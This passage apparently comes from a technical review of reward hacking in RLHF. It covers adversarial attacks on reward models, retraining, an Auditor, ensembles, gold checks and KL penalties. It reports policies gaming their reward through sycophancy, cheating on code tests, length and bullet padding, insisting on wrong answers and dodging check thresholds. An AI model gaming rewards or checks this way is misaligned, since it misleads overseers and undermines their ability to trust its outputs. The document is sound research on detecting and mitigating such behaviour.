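A search can also target an invariance directly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) targets invariance to wording, again with the Skywork Llama 8B model. It starts from pairs of answers that the reward model ranks correctly and identifies the words in both answers that most affect the scores. GPT-4o then replaces those words while trying to keep the meaning. After up to 15 rounds, the reward model reversed its preference in 41% of the pairs from a set of safety conversations and in 63% of those from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

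A fixed list of rewrites, such as the 28 kinds in reWordBench, can't adapt to the reward model in this way, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be kinds of rewrite they didn't try. But the reversal rates probably overstate how much the reward model depends on wording. Over fifteen rounds, a close ranking has many opportunities to reverse by chance, and GPT-4o's replacements may have changed the meaning slightly. The reward model also ranked only 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly initially, so many of those correct rankings may have been narrow. The rates also don't show how far the scores moved, which matters more for optimization.

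## Does retraining on new data repair the reward model?

Once a search has found answers that a reward model overrates, developers can label them, add them to the training data and train the reward model again. The new data covers the kinds of answers on which a trained invariance is most likely to fail. In experiments, retraining kept policies improving for longer, but they still exploited new errors. Retraining also requires correct labels for answers unlike those that annotators have seen.

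### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues built the Adv-RM attack to produce training data. They kept the attack policy's high-scoring answers on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an above-average answer from the starting policy and labeled that answer the winner, without anyone having to read either one. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

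With real preference data, policies trained on the retrained reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In an experiment with a gold reward, retraining only slightly raised the policy's peak quality, but it kept quality from falling later in training. Retraining therefore helps most when developers can't tell where quality peaks. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark alone would have shown almost no difference.

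Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. For example, if most attacks on a reward model leave out punctuation, it learns little else from another thousand of them.

Two rounds of Adv-RM also take three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. The ordinary run took 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another attack policy and another reward model.

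### What a failed attack shows

The attack's failure after two rounds is weak evidence that the reward model is sound. By then the reward model has trained on the kinds of errors this attack finds, and the attack's search method hasn't changed. The attack also misses errors that its two reward models share, so retraining doesn't correct them and the last attack doesn't reveal them. Its search also excludes gibberish like TOMPA's, and Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on such text to future work.

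*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) measures how well training a reward model against one attack protects it from others. In three of the attacks, a search edits a wrong answer for up to 512 rounds, stopping if it outscores the right one. The first uses typos and word shuffles, the second uses tokens chosen with the reward model's gradients, and the third uses plausible words suggested by a language model. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the right answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against reward models with 3 billion parameters.

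| Training | Typos and shuffles | Gradient-chosen tokens | Plausible words | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against typos and shuffles | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Against gradient-chosen tokens | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Equal scores for paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
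| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The protection from retraining carried over only partly. Of these methods, training the model to score paraphrases equally is the closest to training an invariance, and it helped least. Even after combined training, plausible word swaps succeeded almost every time, although they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be errors by the reward model, because swapping a word can correct a wrong answer.

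Combined training still helped when a policy was optimized against the reward model. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers. At the stronger of two KL penalties, Gemini chose the policy trained with the more robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40%. They did not include Adv-RM in these comparisons, and they note that Adv-RM's own evaluation had not covered standard attacks.

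In another experiment, an ordinary policy exploited a retrained reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a clinical task in which researchers turned examples of the behaviors a policy had exploited into about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the original 30,000. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. The retraining may well have corrected the old errors, but enough others remained for the policy to exploit.

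Patching has similar limits when the reward is a set of explicit rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers patched loopholes for 100 rounds, and the policies kept finding more. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism behind it.

Retraining worked better on the narrow failure that Zhao and colleagues found, in which a judge accepted answers with no content. They added 20,000 negative examples to 160,000 existing ones and report that the new judge was also robust to attacks and datasets absent from its training data. This error is unusually easy to label, because an answer with no content is wrong for every question.

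### Adding an auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to recognize when a policy is exploiting the reward model. The Auditor reads the reward model's last internal state and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. Its opponent, a policy called the Hacker, earns reward for both a high score from the reward model and a high A.

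The Auditor's good examples are preferred answers from the original data, which the researchers validate with a separate measure for each task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker and must meet two conditions. They outscore the preferred answer, and in the reward model's internal representation they differ from the rejected answer in another direction than the preferred answer does. Developers then freeze the Auditor and train a normal policy on

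score × A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. In one test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, such answers would keep about 79% and 4% of their scores. The formula works as a penalty only if scores are positive, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 raises it to −0.08. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary, so developers have to choose it with care.

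Beigi and colleagues also ran an outside test of Adv-RM's retraining, comparing it with their own method and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B policies, with a separate experiment for each of the three problems.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness, same experiment | Answer length, in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
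| None (start) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in cheating. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining increases to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. This fits Adv-RM's known weakness at detecting errors that its reward models share, but the researchers may also have tuned Adv-RM less carefully than their own method.

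The paper says the Auditor outperforms retraining because it monitors continuously, while retraining is a one-time fix. But the Auditor is frozen while the policy trains, so the policy faces a fixed reward in both cases. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from what it learned over many rounds against the Hacker, or from being a separate network trained for the task.

The Auditor was also poor at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of exploit. It ranked a genuine answer above a coding exploit only 58% of the time when trained on sycophancy and 55% when trained on length, where guessing would give 50%. The Auditor could therefore miss a new kind of exploit that a policy discovers.

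### Collecting new preferences in rounds

Developers can also use iterated RLHF, which needs no attacker. They collect preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, optimize a policy against it and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts.

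Retraining worked best when each reward model was trained on the preferences from all rounds so far and the policy restarted from its original starting point. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances.

Part of this gain comes from having more data, since the combined dataset grew from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But the source of the data also matters, since gold reward held up much better even when Wolf and colleagues kept the dataset the same size and used only the latest answers.

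When each round continued from the previous round's policy, policies that had overoptimized in an early round did not recover, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model doesn't automatically repair a policy damaged by an earlier one, partly because the damaged policy produces less varied answers, which gives reinforcement learning less to choose from.

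The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the gap between the proxy and gold score distributions widened again once the policy had moved far enough. Wolf and colleagues didn't track nuisance features, so the results don't show which errors the new data corrected.

More rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge, that is, to reach a point where retraining on the new policy's answers gives back the same reward model. A theorem that would guarantee convergence requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers. But by the odds rule, at the β of 0.0001 used here, changing a score gap by 0.001 points multiplies the optimal odds by e^10, about 22,000.

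### Gold checks during training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues left the proxy as it was and let the gold reward score some of the policy's answers during training. An unchecked answer earns its proxy score. A checked one earns

gold − F · max(0, proxy − gold − τ)

where F is the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance, set so that 90% of the starting policy's answers would escape a fine. Suppose the proxy score is 2, the gold score is 1 and τ is 0.6. With F = 5 the answer earns −1, and with F = 50 it earns −19.

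The runs used the Qwen policy and proxy. They varied the probability of a check, p, while keeping p · F equal to 1, so that the expected fine for overrated answers stayed the same. Two Gemma 4 models judged the final policy's win rate against the starting one.

| Answers checked | F | Number of checks | Win rate | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 | 20% |
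| 5%, at random | 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 | 11% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 15,400 | 0.680 | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 25,200 | 0.731 | 5% |
| All | 0 | 307,200 | 0.757 | −26% |

Rare, severe checks halved the unbacked share but barely changed the win rate. Wang and colleagues think these checks make training too noisy. At p = 0.02, only about ten of the 512 answers in each step get a check, and one huge penalty can dominate the update.

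Frequent checks also supply more information. The runs at 20% used ten times as many gold scores as those at 2%, even when the expected fine was equal. The runs without a fine partly separate the effect of this information from that of the fine. At 5%, checks alone raised the win rate by 0.014, while checks with a fine raised it by 0.043, so the fine also contributed. Every run at 20% included a fine, so the results don't separate the two effects at that rate.

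The targeted checks covered answers that the Qwen proxy scored far higher than the Llama proxy did. They gave the best result short of checking every answer, but the gain per check was about the same as with random checks. The share of answers checked also grew as the policy changed. The score-gap threshold would have selected 5% of the starting policy's answers, but it selected 8.2% of those written during training.

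A policy may also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Scores just under it were 3.7% more common than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% under random checks. The confidence interval for the difference narrowly includes zero, so this is weak evidence.

### Where the labels come from

Adv-RM labels its data by assuming that the starting policy's answer is better than the attack. Human judges confirmed this for 79% of the attacks they read on Nemotron 340B, so without further filtering, about a fifth of the automatic labels for that model would be wrong or doubtful. Labeling with an AI judge instead could make the labels worse, since Llama 405B missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B.

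The gold rewards in the other experiments avoid this problem because their scores are defined as true quality. Real annotators can make mistakes on strange answers, and if they prefer a confident tone, their new comparisons will train the reward model to score it higher. Gold checks with penalties are especially demanding because they need a number on the same scale as the proxy score, and people usually only say which of two answers is better.

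Letting the system label its own answers doesn't solve the problem either. In a survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that rewards generated entirely by the model often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. They also warn that a policy and an evaluator trained together can settle into reward hacking that is harder to see.

A failed invariance should be easier to repair than most errors, because developers can construct training pairs in a way that determines their labels. For example, they could strip the formatting from the optimized policy's answers and train the reward model to score each answer and its plain copy equally, without needing a judge for every pair. They would still have to decide whether the formatting helps readers of these answers, and repeat the work as the policy changes. None of these experiments tested this repair.

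## Do reward model ensembles close the gap?

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine into one. Unlike retraining a reward model, using an ensemble doesn't require new labels for the policy's answers. The members learn to score the training answers similarly, but their scores for unfamiliar answers depend more on accidents of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. If one member overrates a strange answer, the others should score it lower, and combining the scores cautiously can keep the policy from exploiting the error. This only works if the members make different errors.

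### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. A second takes the minimum. A third takes the mean minus the standard deviation, so that disagreement among members lowers the reward. Suppose an ensemble of five scores an ordinary answer and two bad ones:

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
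| Bad, overrated by one member | 6, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 3.9 |

A policy optimized against the first member alone would favor the answer that member scores 6. All three rules score that answer below the ordinary one. But they also score the answer that every member overrates far above the ordinary one, and subtracting the standard deviation lowers the overrated answer's score by only half a point.

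The mean is the least cautious rule. If the first member's score were 9 instead of 6, the mean would be 2.2 and the bad answer would win, while the other two rules would still reject it. The minimum rejects a bad answer as long as one member doesn't overrate it, but it also rejects any good answer that a single member underrates.

The cautious rules require the members' scores to be on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because each member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one member's constant is 10 points below the others', that member nearly always gives the lowest score, and the other four then have no effect on the minimum. The constant doesn't change how the mean ranks answers to that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on (r_winner + r_loser)² during training, which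 pulls each pair's average score toward zero.

### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao's gold reward experiment with ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate annotator disagreement. They tested combining the members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

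The experiments used best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when they were combined using either of the two cautious rules.

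In PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, β = 0.01, stopped it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

These results are encouraging, but the setup favored ensembles. The label errors were random, so the data contained no systematic mistake that all five members could learn. Human annotators who like long answers would introduce such a mistake.

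Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and they varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data; for summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time, and the members' rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning.

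This variety improved the summaries picked by best-of-n selection. With the mean rule, summaries chosen by an ensemble of the largest models with different pretraining seeds had a win rate of 90% against the starting policy's summaries, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have made some of the same errors as the models it was judging. Ensembles also did better when Google's PaLM 2 was the judge, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first judge's did.

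### Errors that every member shares

The hacks that remained in Eisenstein's experiments involved familiar nuisance features. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. This happened with three of the five ensemble members and with the mean of all five, even though the other two favored lists less. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained on factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and such summaries are harder to get wrong.

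Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. For example, five straight lines fitted to short answers could all give a 600-word answer a similar score that is much too high.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. If each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

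σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five members and independent errors, the variance falls to 20% of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 60%, and even an unlimited number of members would leave 50%. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of existing reward models, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, and that model's mistakes look like an error shared by all the others.

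An ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. The scores 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 could describe an answer whose quality is 4.4, or one whose quality is 1.4 and which every member overrates, by 3 points on average. Any statistic computed from the scores is the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

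In a further test, a very weak model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had done best on separate data. Neither the minimum nor any other rule tested was reliably better than the mean. With so few correct solutions, the test could have missed moderate differences between the rules, but it gives no reason to expect a better rule to make up for errors that the reward models share.

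### Averaging weights instead of scores

A conventional ensemble is slow because every member has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports a measured slowdown of 4.04 times for four members. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), a method from 2024, avoid this by averaging the members' parameters into a single network. The members start from the same model, so WARM can't use the differences in pretraining that helped in Eisenstein's experiments. It also outputs only one score, so there is no disagreement between members to penalize.

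*Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that none of WARM, InfoRM and RRM stopped RLHF from amplifying a bias in the policy's answers. With PPO, the share of biased answers rose fastest under WARM and eventually reached 100%. It rose more slowly under InfoRM and RRM, but so did the policy's win rate, which reached 0.64 and 0.70 compared with more than 0.9 under WARM. WARM's faster rise in bias may therefore partly reflect faster learning overall. With best-of-n, the bias increased almost identically under all three because they all scored the biased answers higher.

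Fu and Xue also compared ways of combining scores in PPO, using four ensemble members that differed in random seed. They judged each policy against one trained with their own reward model, which merges several specialized subnetworks into one. The policy trained on the mean score came closest, winning 17.6% of comparisons and losing 22.0%. The policy trained on the minimum won 11.5% and lost 28.3%. Coste and colleagues had found the cautious rules safer, so the best rule seems to depend on the setup.

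### Two recent training runs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026), Rentschler and Roberts tested evaluators from different model families. They asked each evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the policy was its own evaluator, its accuracy on school maths problems rose from about 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that the answer was correct.

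Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging log probabilities is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The policy therefore probably found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. Rentschler and Roberts concluded the same from reading its answers.

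These evaluators were general language models, not reward models trained on preferences, and the training objective had no KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues had needed with PPO. So the run doesn't rule out that an ensemble with a penalty would have prevented the collapse. But showing a single evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts worked better than adding evaluators, and prevented most of the collapse.

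The other test comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen policy on the minimum of the Qwen and Llama proxies. These two proxies favored opposite behaviors, invented details and evasive answers, so they should have made a good pair. Here is how the ensemble compared with the Qwen proxy alone after 600 steps:

| Measure | Qwen proxy alone | Minimum of both proxies |
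|---|---|---|
| Judge win rate against the starting policy | 0.666 | 0.614 |
| Gold reward, in standard deviations | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Unbacked share of the proxy gain | 41% | 22% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 424 | 728 |

The judges found the ensemble's policy worse, but it scored slightly higher on the gold reward, and more of its gain also appeared there. The ensemble was run with only two seeds, and their results differed noticeably, although both had lower win rates than the average without the ensemble. It is therefore unclear whether the ensemble made the answers worse overall, but it clearly made them longer.

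The ensemble takes the minimum of the two scores, so the proxy that scores an answer lower determines its reward. Training on the Llama proxy alone had lengthened this policy's answers to 847 tokens. The ensemble may have kept the Llama proxy's tendency to reward longer answers while blocking some of the errors that only one proxy makes.

### When disagreement signals a bad answer

The third rule assumes that disagreement among members is a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this before building their Adv-RM attack, which searches for answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. They trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold reward model, then checked whether the gold reward was lower for answers where the two models' scores differed more.

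The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attack's answers, so disagreement explained less than 1% of the variation in quality in the first case and about half in the second. Large disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but small differences were mostly noise. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout policy training isn't ideal, because most answers in training are ordinary and the penalty would add noise to their scores.

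The correlation of −0.70 also leaves out bad answers that both models overrate, because the attack does not find them. But a policy trained on an ensemble gets the highest reward for answers that all members score highly.

### Ensembles of invariant reward models

None of these studies trained the members of an ensemble to ignore a nuisance feature, so we can only infer how well such an ensemble would work. If all the members train on the same augmented pairs, they share the same gaps. For example, if none of the pairs vary how confident an answer sounds, no member is trained to ignore a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting several features at once doesn't solve the problem if developers validate the result only on an audit distribution. Correcting several members has the same limitation, since all of them can pass the same audit and still respond to the feature in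 the policy's new answers.

A shared gap doesn't have to produce a shared error, however. Where the data leave the score open, the members may respond to the feature in different directions. Suppose all five members give a plain answer 2 points, and adding bullets changes their scores as follows:

| Change in each member's score | Change in mean | Change in minimum | Change in mean minus standard deviation |
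|---|---|---|---|
| +0.7, −0.3, +0.4, −0.6, −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| +0.5, +0.6, +0.4, +0.7, +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

In the first row, the members' errors cancel in the mean, so the ensemble is invariant to bullets in this example even though no individual member is. The cautious rules break the invariance by turning the members' disagreement into a penalty on bullets. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.6 points divides the odds of the bulleted answer by about 400. In the second row, all three rules reward bullets. The mean is therefore the natural choice for preserving an invariance, while the minimum protects better against an answer that one member greatly overrates.

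Ensemble members that share a base model and training pairs are more likely to resemble the second row. Using different base models might help, as might training each member for invariance with a different method, such as mismatched prompts for one and rewritten answers for another. Developers could check for shared errors by removing the bullets from the optimized policy's answers and rescoring them with each member. If most members' scores fall, the members share a preference for bullets that averaging won't remove.

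## Do limits on the policy keep it where the invariance holds?

Retraining and ensembles are meant to make scores more accurate on the policy's new answers. Developers can also leave the reward model alone and limit how far the policy moves, so that it keeps writing answers like the ones they tested the reward model on. The usual limit is the KL penalty, which works well against rare bad answers but does little about nuisance features that the reference policy already uses often.

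### When a scoring error outweighs the penalty

Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer with probability p, and the reward model scores it s points above all other answers, which score the same. A policy that always gave the bad answer would be ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy and would pay a penalty of β · ln(1/p). The bad answer takes over when s exceeds roughly that amount. Its exact share of the optimal policy's output is

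p · e^(s/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(s/β))

If p is one in a million and s is 10, the share is 2% at β = 1, 62% at β = 0.7 and 99.8% at β = 0.5. Halving β can therefore take the policy from hardly ever giving the bad answer to nearly always giving it.

The table shows how many excess points three kinds of answer need to make up half of the output.

| Answer | Reference probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.005 |
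|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer with bullet points | 30% | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| An introductory phrase and nothing else | One in a million | 13.8 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| The highest-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found | e^(−1,340) | 1,340 | 134 | 6.7 |

The text that Kwa and colleagues found scored about 2.6 points above an average answer, so β would have to fall below 0.002 for it to dominate the policy's output. TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points, but it is about 15 times as long as Kwa and colleagues' text. If its tokens are as improbable as theirs, β would have to fall below about 0.0013. Most KL penalties would prevent both texts. The introductory phrase is much easier for the policy to reach. A process reward model with scores from 0 to 1 can overrate it by at most 1 point, but that is enough at any β below 0.07.

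The penalty does almost nothing to stop the policy from using more bullet points. At β = 0.1, a reward bias of a tenth of a point in their favor is enough to put them in most answers. Developers have to remove such a bias from the reward model itself. They have a good chance of finding it by auditing the reference policy's answers, because many of those answers contain bullet points.

Two simplifications make the bad answer look easier to reach than it is. The first is that all other answers score the same. In fact their scores vary, so the policy can also gain by favoring the best of them. If those scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million bad answer has to score at least 5.3 points above average to take over, whatever the value of β. The second is that the policy can learn to repeat the bad answer without first writing it during training. With about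 307,000 samples, as in the runs of *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an unchanged policy would have only a 26% chance of writing a one-in-a-million answer.

### What the KL penalty does in training

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalties. Whatever the penalty, policies that had moved equally far had the same gold reward. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At equal distance, the penalized policies had more proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, and that limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the KL penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

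The evidence from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* is more favorable to the penalty, but weak. Gold reward fell less under the tightest penalties than under the loosest one, where it dropped by 0.067 standard deviations. However, Wang and colleagues saw that drop in a single run, and their measure showed an average drop of 0.02 even in simulations with no real loss. Some policies in the main runs lost as much, although the penalty there was stronger.

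The penalty in the main runs may have prevented a collapse, but it didn't keep the policies near the answers the proxies were trained on, and it didn't prevent the Qwen proxy from starting to overreward formatting.

A tighter limit on the policy can preserve a correction to the reward model, at least for a while. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, the reward model edited to discourage formatting ended up encouraging it under the looser limit (β = 0.005) but not under the tighter one (β = 0.02). This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether limits protect an invariance, though it covers only three small policies and one edit.

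### Limiting the score instead of the distance

If a KL penalty mostly works like early stopping, developers could instead stop training at a chosen proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning reach more similar gold rewards at equal proxy reward than at equal KL divergence, so proxy reward may be a better measure of how much optimization has taken place.

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, constrained RLHF, in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to a single learned reward model. In this version, developers first train policies without a KL penalty to find the proxy score at which gold reward peaks. They then train a new policy to reach that score while staying close to the reference policy. During training, a multiplier adjusts the weight on the reward model's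 score, rising when the policy is below the target and falling when it is above. The original method used a smooth function to keep the multiplier between −1 and 1. The adaptation uses a simple cutoff instead because the smooth function left the multiplier high for too long after the policy reached its target.

Constrained RLHF needs a gold measure and a deliberately overoptimized run to find its target score. That target is an average, so a policy can reach it with better content or with more bullet points. The constraint can limit the total damage from a broken invariance, but it doesn't steer the policy away from features such as bullet points.

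### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty relies on extreme scores being so rare under the reference policy that producing them often enough to raise the average much requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, that is, when the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Some policies can then get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

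To see why, suppose a policy puts a total probability of 10/t on answers that score above some threshold t, which raises its average score by about 10 points or more. The KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were under the reference policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference probability of a score above t is t^(−3), with a light one, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
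|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score takes less KL divergence as the policy exploits rarer and more extreme errors. With the light tail, it always takes about 10 nats. The theorem only shows that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think a hard cap on KL divergence would make the problem worse, because a policy at the cap can gain more score for the same divergence by exploiting errors more severely than by writing better answers.

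They also prove that if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. This happens because quality and error enter the formula for the optimal policy as separate factors, so if they are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under the optimal policy. Quality then rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model.

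Independence is a strong assumption, and it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other answers exactly. A score of 6 is then about 300,000 times more likely to come from a mediocre answer than from an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores raises average quality toward a limit of 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but high scores still favor the better of the mediocre answers.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao's policies got worse.

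Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails by scoring 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat with the Starling 7B reward model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. But 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about one-in-a-million answers, and the reachability arithmetic shows that those can matter.

One simple remedy is to clip the scores to a fixed range, which makes heavy tails impossible but also removes any extra reward for exceptional answers. Another is to cap how many times more probable any answer becomes. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier LessWrong post, notes that such a cap still improves answers where KL divergence fails. With a cap of 1,000, a one-in-a-million answer could make up at most 0.1% of the output. Best-of-n sampling already has such a cap, equal to n.

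### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing a different distance, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(policy ‖ reference policy) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1

The average is over answers the policy writes. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly as the ratio increases. If a policy gives a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, the ratio for that answer is 10,000. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

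An answer's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty of β · χ². With β = 0.5, the one-in-a-million answer with 10 excess points makes up 99.8% of the output under the KL penalty and 11 in a million under the chi-squared penalty.

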